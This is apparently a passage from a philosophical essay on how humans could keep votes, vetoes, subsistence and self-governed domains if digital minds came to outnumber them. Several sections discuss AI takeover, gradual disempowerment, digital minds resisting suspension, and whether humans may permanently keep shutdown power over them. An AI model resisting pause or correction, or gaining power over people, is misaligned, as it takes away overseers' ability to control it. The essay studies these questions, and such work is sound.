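Caviola and Saad ran their survey in February and March 2025. The 67 participants included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. Their median estimate of the probability that somebody will have created a digital mind was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2050. For 2040, the forecasters' median was 15 percent and the AI experts' was 50 percent.

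Participants also estimated how fast the digital population would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system built by 2040. In the median estimates, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a million humans after two years and a trillion after ten. If each mind had about the same capacity as a human, humans would have less than 1 percent of the votes after ten years. Some participants expected far slower growth, so the mean estimate for reaching a trillion was about 500 years, even excluding those who said it would never happen.

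These figures measure capacity for welfare, but elections depend on the number of voters. If a billion super-beneficiaries each had a thousand times a human's capacity, they would together have the capacity of a trillion humans, yet humans would still outnumber them eight to one. Several participants also doubted that anyone could tell where one digital mind ends and another begins.

The median participant thought there was a 70 percent chance that a sizable number of digital minds would consistently demand civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote. But the median forecast was that only 30 percent of human citizens would support civil rights for digital minds ten years after the first one appeared. So digital minds could outnumber humans well before they were allowed to vote. These are rough guesses, and only 50 of the 67 participants answered the questions about public support.

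### Why digital minds should have a vote

Humans could avoid being outvoted by never letting digital minds vote. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that this could be a serious wrong. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma thinks about as well as an ordinary adult. She has to live under human laws, but she can't vote, own property or sign a contract. The company doesn't let her form political opinions, because they might annoy customers. Bradley and Saad think she has a significant interest in having a say in arrangements that affect her, as any rational agent with her capacities would.

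Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar go further in *Artificial Persons*. They start from John Rawls's view that someone is a full and equal citizen if they have two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting on them. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. They argue that neither power requires feelings, so a system that felt nothing could still be entitled to vote. They also object to making candidates prove that they have feelings, because no human could prove it to every reasonable skeptic either and making citizens try would be insulting.

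They don't think any current system has both powers, because current systems apply their moral understanding too inconsistently and can't yet pursue a view of the good over anything like a lifetime. The powers also have to persist. A program that ran for a few minutes might feel something, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. Requiring persistence would keep some short-lived copies off the electoral roll.

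The argument for including Emma is stronger than the one for including a system without feelings. Such a system could have goals that the law helps or frustrates, but most of Caviola and Saad's experts doubted that anything could go well or badly for it. A human government that refused the vote to 80 billion minds like Emma would be very hard to defend.

Emma's story also shows why equal votes are risky. OpenMind controls her opinions, and when she starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, its engineers delete the belief. If each copy of Emma had a vote, OpenMind could produce a majority for whatever it wanted. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that giving digital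 people some rights could make a takeover easier by increasing their legitimate power. It says the case is stronger for rights to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. But a mind with only those rights would depend on human goodwill to keep them, as the subjects of Shue's kindly dictator depend on his.

### Votes in proportion to what is at stake

Votes can be fair without being equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, and strong feelings alone don't increase it. This explains why only a town's residents decide where its bus stops go. In a general election, everyone's stakes are roughly similar, so equal votes are acceptable.

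Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three reasons for the principle. It shows people more respect than letting those who are barely affected overrule those who are badly affected, it gives people more control over their own lives, and under certain assumptions it picks the best outcome. In a choice between two options, each person's vote is weighted by how much better one option is than the other for that person, adjusted to give priority to the worse off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the greater total weighted benefit wins.

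For super-beneficiaries, this result depends heavily on the adjustment. Suppose a plan would lower each human's well-being from 4 to 1 and raise each super-beneficiary's from 10,000 to 10,100. Eight billion humans vote against it, and 80 billion super-beneficiaries vote for it.

| How well-being counts | Weight of one human | Weight of one super-beneficiary | Total weight, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
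| At face value | 3 | 100 | Passes, 8,000 to 24 |
| As its square root | 1 | 0.5 | Passes, 40 to 8 |
| As its logarithm | 1.39 | 0.01 | Fails, 11 to 0.8 |

If stakes are measured on a logarithmic scale, proportional voting protects humans better than equal voting would, because the super-beneficiaries are already so well off that the plan makes little difference to them. This protection disappears if the digital minds also face a terrible loss. A mind that will be deleted if it loses the vote may have as much at stake as a human who will starve, in which case the larger group wins.

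The principle also gives people an incentive to create minds with a lot at stake. A developer who can't win by making a billion copies might instead build a few minds that would gain enormously from the developer's favorite policy. Somebody would have to measure those stakes, and humans might be unable to check the result. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also defend weighting votes by how much a decision affects people, but they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections.

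The principle doesn't give anyone extra votes for being clever. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes, because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. They do accept a minimum level of competence, and a trustee may vote on behalf of anyone below it, such as a young child. A superior mind might set that minimum above the human level. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could answer that a competence test has to be publicly defensible, and that ordinary adults would be harmed by being officially ranked as incompetent. A minimum age does little of this harm, because everyone starts out below it.

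Proportionality is a good reason for humans to have more than 9 percent of the power in decisions that could ruin them. It also suggests leaving purely human matters to humans. But it can't guarantee humans a voice, because their share of the power shrinks whenever other minds have more to gain or lose. A guarantee has to set a minimum that doesn't depend on how much other minds have at stake.

### One vote for all the copies of a mind

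Society could make all the copies of a digital mind share one vote. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two copies can be more alike than a person at 20 and the same person at 70, and suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies to reduce the incentive to make them.

Co-owners of an apartment often share a vote in this way at building meetings, which works because they have similar interests in the roof and the elevator. Households are a worse precedent. In 1820 the philosopher James Mill argued that women could do without the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included their own. The men's interests often didn't include the women's, and married women in England had little control even over their own earnings. Copies of a digital mind could also grow apart,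 and after ten years in different jobs they might disagree about as much as human siblings do.

Online voting already has a related problem, because one person can pose as thousands of voters. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses ways to give each real human exactly one vote, including "pseudonym parties", where people prove they are distinct by turning up in person. These methods exclude software, so they can't tell one digital voter from another. A developer could also get around a rule about exact copies by making each mind slightly different.

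Making all copies of a mind share one vote might also give humans too much power. If all 80 billion digital minds were copies of a thousand originals, they would have a thousand votes against humans' 8 billion. It might be fairer to let each copy earn its own vote over time. Humans usually wait 18 years to vote, and copies could wait as long, though that would feel like 18,000 years to a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human.

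### Fixed shares and reserved seats

A constitution could give humans a fixed share of the votes, such as 25 percent, however many digital minds there are. Lebanon's parliament had a similar rule from 1943, with six Christian members for every five Muslims, based on a 1932 census. The government never took another census, partly because the result would have threatened the arrangement. Muslims became the majority, and their resentment of the ratio contributed to the civil war that began in 1975. A 1989 peace agreement gave each group half the seats. A digital population could outgrow a fixed ratio in months instead of decades.

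A formula could adjust the shares automatically. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, find that if groups of different sizes each send one delegate, the delegates' votes should be proportional to the square root of each group's size. This would give 8 billion humans 24 percent of the votes alongside 80 billion digital minds. Alongside 800 billion, humans would have 9 percent, instead of the 1 percent they would have under proportional voting. But the formula assumes that people's opinions don't depend on which group they belong to. Kurz and colleagues find that when opinion divides along group lines, the fair weights quickly become proportional to population. Humans would therefore lose this argument for extra weight in conflicts that set them against digital minds, when they would need it most.

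Reserved seats guarantee a group a set number of representatives instead of a share of the total. New Zealand created four parliamentary seats for Māori in 1867, when their share of the population would have entitled them to about fifteen. The number stayed at four until the 1990s. In 2004 parliament passed a law that put most of the country's foreshore and seabed under state ownership, despite strong Māori opposition. The dispute led to the creation of the Māori Party, which won several of the reserved seats. After the 2008 election the party agreed to support a new government, which promised to review the law. Parliament replaced the law in 2011.

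Reserved seats give a minority a public voice and sometimes a bargaining position, but they don't stop a united majority from outvoting it. They would help humans most if digital minds belonged to competing parties.

### Double majorities and vetoes

Under a double majority rule, a law passes only if most humans and most digital minds vote for it, whatever the size of each group. This protects humans even if all digital minds vote together.

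The 1960 constitution of Cyprus required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament for laws on taxes, elections and local government. Parliament had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, so eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax law that the other 42 members supported. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriots used this power to press complaints about other parts of the constitution, and the government lost its authority to collect some taxes. At the end of 1963 the president proposed abolishing the separate majorities, among other changes. Fighting broke out within weeks, and power-sharing collapsed.

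A double majority is dangerous when a government can't function without new laws. It is safer for constitutional amendments, because the existing rules continue if the two groups disagree.

A veto on vital interests is narrower in principle, because a minority can stop only laws that threaten something essential to it. Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement sought to protect unionists and nationalists from each other by letting any 30 of the assembly's 108 members demand that a measure win support from both communities. In 2015 unionists used this procedure to block same-sex marriage after a narrow majority of the assembly had voted for it, although the measure didn't threaten unionists as a community.

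The Northern Irish rule let the members decide when to use the veto. A human veto would be less open to abuse if the constitution listed the interests the veto covered and a court decided whether a law affected them. The list could be the entitlements in the floor, such as protection from being killed and a fixed ration of food and energy. The court would have to include human judges, since otherwise a digital majority could decide that no law affected those interests.

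Any rule with separate groups also has to say who belongs to which. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution reserves the presidency and one chamber of parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this unlawfully discriminated against a Roma man and a Jewish man who couldn't stand for either. People who had uploaded their minds to computers could face the same problem, but if they counted as human, one of them might make a billion copies and take over the human vote.

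### Whether a guaranteed human voice is minority rule

The most serious objection to all these devices is that ruling minorities have used them before. South Africa's 1983 constitution set up separate chambers of parliament for white, Coloured and Indian voters. The white chamber had more members than the other two combined, and the Black majority had no chamber at all. The government's supporters said separate institutions protected each group. Humans would also be a once-dominant minority asking for special powers because they feared the majority. If white South Africans had no right to those powers, it isn't obvious why humans would have a right to them.

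Equal votes don't always produce political equality. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh (2021) argues that strict majority rule doesn't account for the power that comes from numbers. Members of a persistent minority have the same formal vote as everyone else but much less power, so unequal procedures, such as federalism, are sometimes necessary for equality. This argument applies to humans outnumbered by billions of like-minded digital copies, but not if digital minds disagree among themselves and humans are often on the winning side.

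*When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes minority protections that are essential to liberal democracy from others that are contrary to it. The main difference here is whether the minority is stopping others from harming it or giving them orders. Apartheid denied most people the vote and let a minority make laws for them. A human veto over laws that would let humans starve leaves digital minds free to vote and to govern themselves in everything else.

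But a veto can give a minority control when it already owns nearly everything. Zimbabwe's independence constitution reserved 20 of 100 seats in the lower house for whites, who were about 3 percent of the population. For ten years, it also restricted the government's power to take land without the owner's agreement. At independence, some 6,000 white farmers owned about two-fifths of the country. Whites couldn't pass laws on their own, but the restriction preserved much of what they had gained from ruling. Humans now own all the world's land and power stations. If they could veto any change to property law, digital minds could have 90 percent of the votes and still need human permission to use electricity.

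So the veto should protect each human's ration, not human wealth in general. Digital minds could then tax humans, buy land from them or outvote them on most questions, and humans would often dislike the results. Humans would lose power, but a minority of 9 percent can't fairly expect to get its way on everything.

Even a justified protection may not last. Zimbabwe's parliament abolished the seats reserved for whites in 1987, as soon as a seven-year guarantee expired. South Africa's transition relied less on special powers for whites. The 1993 interim constitution gave everyone a vote and a bill of rights that courts could enforce. For five years, it also entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 National Assembly seats to a place in the cabinet. The former ruling party left the cabinet in 1996, but its supporters kept their individual rights.

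Humans would have a better claim to a veto if they offered digital minds the same one first. While digital minds are few, a hostile human majority could delete or exploit them. A constitution could let whichever group is smaller block changes to its own basic protections. At first, this would restrain humans more than it helped them.

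## Control over human affairs

The Åland Islands, in the Baltic Sea, belong to Finland, but most of their 30,000 people speak Swedish. They elect one of the 200 members of Finland's parliament. That is about their share by population, but one member hardly ever decides a vote. The islanders also elect their own parliament, which makes the local laws on schools, health care and policing. Finland can't change this arrangement without the consent of the islands' parliament.

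Control over human affairs, the last of the six candidates for the floor, would give humans sole authority over some matters, such as what human schools teach. Digital minds would have no say in these matters, even if they could win every vote on trade or space travel. The Åland islanders have this kind of authority through their own parliament, in addition to the share in common decisions that their seat in Helsinki gives them.

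### Self-determination in law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights share the same Article 1, which recognizes that all peoples have the right of self-determination. They may therefore "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. They may also use their natural resources for their own ends, within limits set by international law. The article adds: "In no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence."

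A people's right to its own means of subsistence differs from a right to food. It belongs to the people as a whole rather than to each person, so it could be satisfied when a people keeps all its farmland but some of its members starve. It also seems to protect the means of producing a living, such as land, water and fisheries. If digital minds took a human community's fields and delivered groceries instead, everyone would eat, but the community would have lost those means and would depend on the deliveries.

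Article 1 isn't one of the seven articles that governments may never suspend, but the right of self-determination it protects has a higher standing in general international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included that right among eight examples of peremptory norms in its 2022 conclusions on the subject. The other seven are the basic rules of humanitarian law and the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid. The list isn't meant to be complete, and it leaves out the right to life, which the Human Rights Committee considers peremptory.

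A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, so a government couldn't lawfully sign a treaty that handed another people over to foreign rule. But these norms exist because states as a whole accept them, and states can replace one by accepting a new norm of the same rank. If digital minds came to control most governments, they could eventually change which norms are peremptory.

The right to self-determination seldom includes independence. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, because a people normally exercises self-determination within an existing state. The court recognized exceptions for colonies and for peoples under foreign subjugation, and said there might be another for a people whose government shuts it out of politics. Humans who shared a government with digital minds might therefore have to settle for autonomy like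 Åland's, though they would have a stronger claim to separate if the majority left them no meaningful say.

Superior ability doesn't override the right to self-government. Colonial powers used to argue that their subjects weren't ready to govern themselves. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. The colonies didn't have to show that they would govern themselves better than the empires had. The same principle would apply to a superior mind that could run human cities more efficiently, although it might object that its superiority is real, whereas the colonizers' supposed superiority was mostly prejudice.

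### Whether humanity is a people

No treaty defines "a people". Experts who met at UNESCO in 1989 suggested some typical features, including a common history, culture, language, religion, territory and economic life. They added that the group must want to be a people and have some way of expressing its identity. Humanity shares a planet and something like a common economy, but speaks thousands of languages and has few institutions of its own, since the UN represents governments.

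The law sometimes treats humanity as an owner. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the rights to deep-seabed minerals to "mankind as a whole", and an authority in Jamaica manages them on its behalf. Humans have also never had to distinguish themselves from a non-human group that could negotiate with them. Colonial rule led hundreds of groups with different languages to demand independence together as Indonesians or Nigerians, and digital minds might unite humans in a similar way.

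Giving the right only to humanity as a whole would be risky, because a human majority could then overrule peoples such as the Ålanders or the Māori. It seems better for each existing people to keep its own right, with common human institutions for the few things they need to do together, such as negotiating with digital minds. If one people made a terrible bargain, the others wouldn't be bound by it.

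One answer to Griffin's doubt about whether groups have human rights comes from a 1990 article on national self-determination by the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz. They argued that people's well-being depends partly on the groups they grow up in, and that these groups can often look after themselves best if they govern themselves. On this view, the interests that matter are those of individuals. The drawback is that the argument depends on circumstances. If humans did just as well under a common government, it would give them little reason to have their own.

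### Who decides about a shared river

Suppose the people of a valley get much of their food by fishing a river that carries 100 cubic meters of water a second. Upstream, digital minds run a one-gigawatt data center on their own land and cool it with river water. If all the heat goes into the river, the water warms by about 2.4°C, from 20°C in summer to 22.4°C. The fish can survive up to 25°C. The digital minds now want to expand the data center to three gigawatts, which would heat the river to about 27°C and kill the fish.

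If human affairs included everything that affects humans, the valley's residents could veto the expansion and almost anything else digital minds did, since the two groups share energy, land and a climate. But the digital minds could destroy the valley's fishery without entering the valley if human affairs included only what happens on human land.

A 1957 arbitration between France and Spain concerned France's plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to generate electricity. France would return the same amount before the river reached Spain, but Spain argued that France needed its agreement. The tribunal ruled that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, but that Spain had no veto. It noted that Spain might have had a case if the returned water had been polluted or had a harmful temperature.

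Under a similar rule, the valley's own government would decide how to divide the valley's water among farms and whether to allow fishing. The guarantee would include the maximum temperature of 25°C, and nobody could vote to raise it, because doing so would deprive the valley of its means of subsistence. This limit allows about 2.1 gigawatts of heat, of which the data center already releases one. A joint body would decide who gets the other 1.1. The digital minds would probably win that vote, even if the humans wanted to build a factory.

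The limit would still be a serious loss for the digital minds, which want 0.9 gigawatts more than the river can support. That would run about 47 million of them if each needs a 120th of the energy that an average human now uses. The best defense of the limit is that software can move to another site or use another kind of cooling, but the humans can't move the river. If there were no other site and existing minds would die, the limit would be much harder to defend, and the humans might have to accept food from elsewhere.

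No one's domain could include the climate. If world energy use rose a hundredfold, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, unless the energy came from sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Humans would need a fixed limit on warming and a vote on any warming below it.

### Controlling AI is a separate demand

Humans could run their own communities without deciding how digital minds live, what they believe or how many copies they make, just as Canadians govern Canada without governing the United States. Controlling AI systems wouldn't necessarily give most humans control over their own lives, since one company or government might control all of those systems.

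Most public statements in 2026 have been about controlling AI systems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people and 313 organizations, holds that "humanity must remain in control" and that humans must be able to override powerful systems and promptly shut them down. It also opposes legal personhood for AI. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 83 percent of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, though the statement they agreed with didn't mention the possibility of an AI with a moral status equal to theirs.

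The clause on personhood forbids granting it to AI systems and forbids designing them "such that they deserve personhood". The second ban would be pointless if no AI could ever deserve personhood. It is a reasonable policy for engineers, since nobody wrongs a mind by never building it. But it doesn't cover what to do if somebody builds such a system anyway, and the first ban would then deny personhood to a mind that deserved it.

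In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue for the ban in more detail. They think a system could deserve the kind of personhood humans have only if it had a unified consciousness that lasted over time and included strong positive and negative experiences. They consider current neural networks unlikely to be conscious, and argue that even conscious ones would have the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because they work as swarms rather than as single lasting subjects.

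Hoel and Aguirre also oppose giving AI systems the more limited personhood that companies have. A company can own property and spend money to influence elections, so an AI that ran a company with no human members could do the same. Delaware is considering a form of company that an AI agent would run by itself. Hoel and Aguirre expect AI systems to use any rights they get to argue for more, until humans lose control. They recommend that natural persons control all AI systems, and that developers use "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

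The case against natural personhood doesn't apply to the minds at issue here. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel writes that it would be inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because a system runs on silicon, and he limits his main conclusion to current AI. A future digital mind with a unified and lasting consciousness could qualify for natural personhood. Qualiaphobic design might not rule out personhood, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could be a person without feeling anything.

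Hoel also argues that AI rights inherently mean a loss of control, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. This is true, but it is not a sufficient reason to refuse rights to someone who deserves them. When Britain gave women equal voting rights in 1928, men became a minority of the electorate, but that did not justify excluding women. The argument is much stronger when the loss of control would leave humans without food or safety, as it might if AI systems could copy themselves into a majority. Even then, the argument supports the particular protections humans need rather than a ban on almost any rights for AI.

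Pope Leo XIV relies more directly on denying that machines are persons. In an address to scientists on October 30, reproduced in the Vatican's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he calls machines tools and quotes his encyclical's claim that they have no experiences or body and feel no joy or pain. He warns that giving them rights could hide human responsibility and leave victims to confront a faceless entity. If a machine did feel joy and pain, most of this reasoning would no longer apply to it.

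He also says that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control, because people on a list of suspects may become mere data. This point is closer to a demand for control over human affairs, so it could hold even if digital minds were persons with the highest moral status. Humans could still insist on human judges in human criminal trials, just as Ålanders can insist on running their own police.

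According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), President Xi said at his November talks with President Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This Chinese account takes no position on personhood. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a narrower American account, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

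The safety argument for human control has the advantage of not depending on AI's moral status. Governments restrain dangerous people even though those people have full moral status. But the argument justifies control only while there is a danger, so it doesn't show that humans should always have control.

These positions are not completely independent. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and led the work on the declaration. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists the institute as a co-organizer of the meeting the Pope addressed. But the Pope had already set out his view in May, and Xi arrived at a similar demand in a different way.

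### Whether humans may rule their equals forever

Suppose digital minds have at least the moral status of humans, and humans permanently keep the power to pause, alter or delete any of them. Even if humans used this power kindly, the digital minds would live at their mercy. Humans would not accept this arrangement if superior minds held the power over them, and they could hardly justify it by their own moral status, which on this assumption is no higher.

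The law of self-determination does not give humans a special claim over digital minds. The UN's 1960 declaration condemns subjecting peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". If humanity can be a people, a lasting community of digital minds probably can be one too, and the law would then protect a digital domain as well as a human one.

Permanent command could also be dangerous. Alexander and Simon warn that if the law doesn't recognize AI persons, there will be a gap between their legal status and the status they think they should have. They point out that such gaps have led to conflict, social breakdown and moral injury in the past. They also suggest that rights would give AI systems less reason to resist suspension, though nobody can yet know whether digital minds would value recognition enough to cooperate.

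Defenders of human command could say that it should be provisional. Parents make decisions for children without claiming to rule them forever, and it may be reasonable to restrict a powerful new mind until it has shown it can be trusted. This would require a test that digital minds could pass and humans could check. If humans could never tell whether a superior mind was trustworthy, the provisional period might never end. Keeping digital minds under control would also do the greatest wrong to those that humans had most reason to fear.

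It seems more defensible to limit the power itself. Humans could keep control of whatever would let other minds break into the human domain, such as the switches at power stations that supply human towns, but have no say in what digital minds believe or how they govern each other. Similarly, a country may stop a neighbor's army at the border without taking over the neighbor's schools. But a superior mind may find ways in that humans haven't thought of, so humans would have to accept more risk than under full command. They may be justified in keeping wider powers as long as the danger is serious and no narrower power would be enough.

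### How authority can remain after influence has gone

The British monarch still has the legal power to refuse a law that parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708. Ministers took over the work of government, and a refusal now would probably cause a crisis that the monarch would lose.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its affairs without any AI seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means such as votes and purchases, and partly because these systems need their work and taxes. This second source of influence weakens if AI can supply both. Losses in one area can cause losses in others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

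A legally guaranteed domain wouldn't prevent this. The river valley could have its own parliament and still get 95 percent of its revenue from the data center. Digital minds might run its hospitals, and after 30 years perhaps no human would know how. The parliament could lawfully dismiss the hospital managers tomorrow, but patients would die, so it never would. Before long it might stop passing laws the managers disliked.

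Humans might also be too slow to use their authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the changes of the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If a human parliament spent a year debating how to regulate a new medical technology, doctors could have stopped using it before the rules passed.

It is uncertain how likely this slow decline is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account, and similar ones, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. If millions of people lost their incomes, for example, strikes or a change of government might interrupt that progress long before humans had lost all influence. But a good subsistence guarantee could make people comfortable enough not to protest.

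To keep real authority, the valley would need some revenue of its own and enough trained humans to keep hospitals and water supplies running, if only at a basic level. It could run them without digital minds one week a year, as some companies practice working without their computers. This would make services more expensive and sometimes worse, and a patient who got a human surgeon that week might reasonably complain. The valley could limit the practice to services people can't survive without.

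### A domain or a share of the vote

A guaranteed domain and a vote in proportion to numbers protect different things:

| | Guaranteed domain | Proportional vote |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | How humans run their own schools, courts and farms, however outnumbered they are | A say in shared matters, such as the river's spare capacity, especially when digital minds disagree |
| What it costs others | Land, water and energy that they can't use or take by a majority vote | Some influence, in line with the number of humans |
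| How it fails | Outsiders revoke it, decisions move beyond it, or humans come to depend on outsiders | Copying shrinks the human share, and a united majority can ignore it |

How much a domain would burden digital minds depends mostly on its size. A tenth of the world's land is slightly less than humans now use for crops, and digital minds might hardly miss it. Half would be much harder to justify if humans were 1 percent of the population. A vote needs no land, but it can delay digital minds, because they would have to wait for humans to decide.

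Hong Kong shows how a domain can be revoked. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy for fifty years from 1997. In 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law without the consent of Hong Kong's own legislature, and Britain could do little except protest. A human domain that depended on a promise from superior minds could end the same way.

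In a milder case, Finland and Åland joined the European Union in 1995, and EU law now covers some matters that Åland's parliament used to decide alone. In 2006 the EU's highest court ruled against Finland because Åland had not banned snus, a kind of oral tobacco. The islanders have no guaranteed seat in the European Parliament. A group that governs its own affairs but has no vote in shared institutions can therefore come to control less as more problems become shared.

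A domain protects humans only from outsiders. A human government could use its authority to silence critics or starve a minority, and tell digital minds they had no right to intervene. The floor's individual guarantees would have to apply inside the domain too, perhaps with a court that included digital judges to hear cases of the worst abuses. Digital minds living there would also need basic protections, and humans should be free to leave.

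Humans should negotiate a domain while they still have something to offer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to advance explosively. In 1921, Finland was a new state and needed the League of Nations to confirm its claim to Åland, where most people wanted to join Sweden. The League confirmed it, and in return Finland promised to protect the islanders' language, land and self-government.

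## Protected wards or self-governing agents

A dog with good owners already has some of the six candidates for the floor. Its owners feed it, keep it warm, take it to the vet and would never have it killed to save money. But the owners also decide where it lives, whether it has puppies and who looks after it when they go on vacation. Humans could live much the same way under digital minds. They would be wards, whose guardians protect their interests but also make decisions for them.

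One way to tell whether guaranteed entitlements give humans more than protection is to ask, for each one, whether a well-kept animal could have it in full. If it could, guaranteeing that entitlement to humans doesn't make them self-governing.

### What a well-kept animal can have

Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council set out the Five Freedoms in 1979, and many vets, charities and regulators still use them:

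- Freedom from hunger and thirst.
- Freedom from discomfort, which requires shelter and a comfortable place to rest.
- Freedom from pain, injury and disease.
- Freedom to express normal behavior, which requires enough space and the company of the animal's own kind.
- Freedom from fear and distress.

Of the Five Freedoms of animal welfare, only the fourth, the freedom to express normal behaviour, concerns what the animal does, and its keeper decides how much space is enough for that. None of the five protects the animal's life, so a farmer can respect them all and still send the herd to slaughter.

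| Candidate | Could a well-kept animal have it in full? | What the Five Freedoms leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes, if its keeper never kills it or lets it die for others' benefit. | Protection from painless killing. |
| Bodily integrity | In part. A keeper can spare it pain and needless surgery, but it can't consent to an operation. | Consent. Vets neuter healthy dogs under anesthetic. |
| Freedom from manipulation | In part. A keeper can avoid tricking it, but it can't examine its own desires. | Almost everything. Breeders produce dogs that want to please people. |
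| Subsistence | Yes, for food, shelter and medical care. | The means to refuse a bad bargain. |
| Political voice | No. | Everything. |
| Control over human affairs | No animal with a keeper has anything like it, though a wild herd might. | Everything. |

Humans who had only what a well-kept animal can have would be safe from killing, hunger and pain. Many humans lack that safety now, and newborns can use nothing more, so the test gives no reason to drop the entitlements that animals could share. But it does show that humans could be guaranteed all of those entitlements and still never decide anything.

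### Wikler's argument for treating ordinary adults as wards

Guardians usually justify taking over someone's decisions by pointing out that the person can't make them well. In a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler considers whether this could one day apply to ordinary adults. He imagines a society where most people have greatly enhanced their intelligence and a minority haven't. The argument goes roughly like this:

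1. Societies let most adults make their own mistakes, even about money or surgery. But they may appoint a guardian for an adult who can't understand such decisions.
2. The justification is that people who lack this competence could ruin their lives, and a guardian can prevent it.
3. How much intelligence someone needs depends on their society. A person who managed well on a farm might struggle in a modern city.
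4. A far abler majority would build a society to suit its own abilities, with contracts, machines and medicines that ordinary adults couldn't understand.
5. Ordinary adults would then be incompetent, and the majority could restrict their liberties for their own good, just as today's majority restricts the liberties of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

Digital minds could play the role of the enhanced majority. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 67 hours to read a million-word contract. A mind that read a thousand times as fast would need four minutes, and might think it irresponsible to let humans sign such contracts.

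The philosopher Michael Gentzel replied in 2023 that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people do the same to those with normal abilities. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers some support for this, since it holds that liberty belongs to anyone capable of improving through free and equal discussion. Ordinary adults have this capacity even if others are much cleverer. If being better at decisions were enough to give someone authority, the tenth of people who decide best would already be entitled to run everyone else's lives.

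On one reading of Mill that Cholbi (2016) describes, paternalism is wrong because it interferes with a person's liberty to act for her own good. A guardian who always chose better than she did would still take that liberty away.

Gentzel's position is convincing if the majority argues only that it is cleverer. It is weaker against the third and fourth steps, because Wikler doesn't need to claim that competence depends on rank. Competence could be a fixed threshold, as liberals usually think, and an abler majority could still push ordinary adults below it by making life more complicated. If humans couldn't understand their contracts, the liberal rule that allows guardians would seem to apply to them.

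A majority should make its society usable by the minority before it takes away anyone's liberty. A city that builds only stairs can't use the lack of ramps to justify keeping wheelchair users at home. If digital minds were the majority, they could write short contracts for humans, or leave humans a domain with laws that humans can follow. Guardianship would be justified, as it is now, only for people who still couldn't manage.

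Mill made an exception for what he called backward societies. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them, and he worked for the East India Company for 35 years. A liberal threshold therefore gives weaker people little protection if stronger people decide who has reached it.

### How the Cherokee became wards

In the 1820s the Cherokee Nation had a written constitution, an elected legislature, courts and schools, and it had signed more than ten treaties with the United States. Georgia wanted the Cherokee land. According to the tribe's complaint to the Supreme Court, Georgia passed laws that divided the territory among five counties, annulled all Cherokee laws and stopped Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people. The Cherokee asked the president for the protection promised by the treaties, but he answered that he had no power to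 protect them against Georgia's laws.

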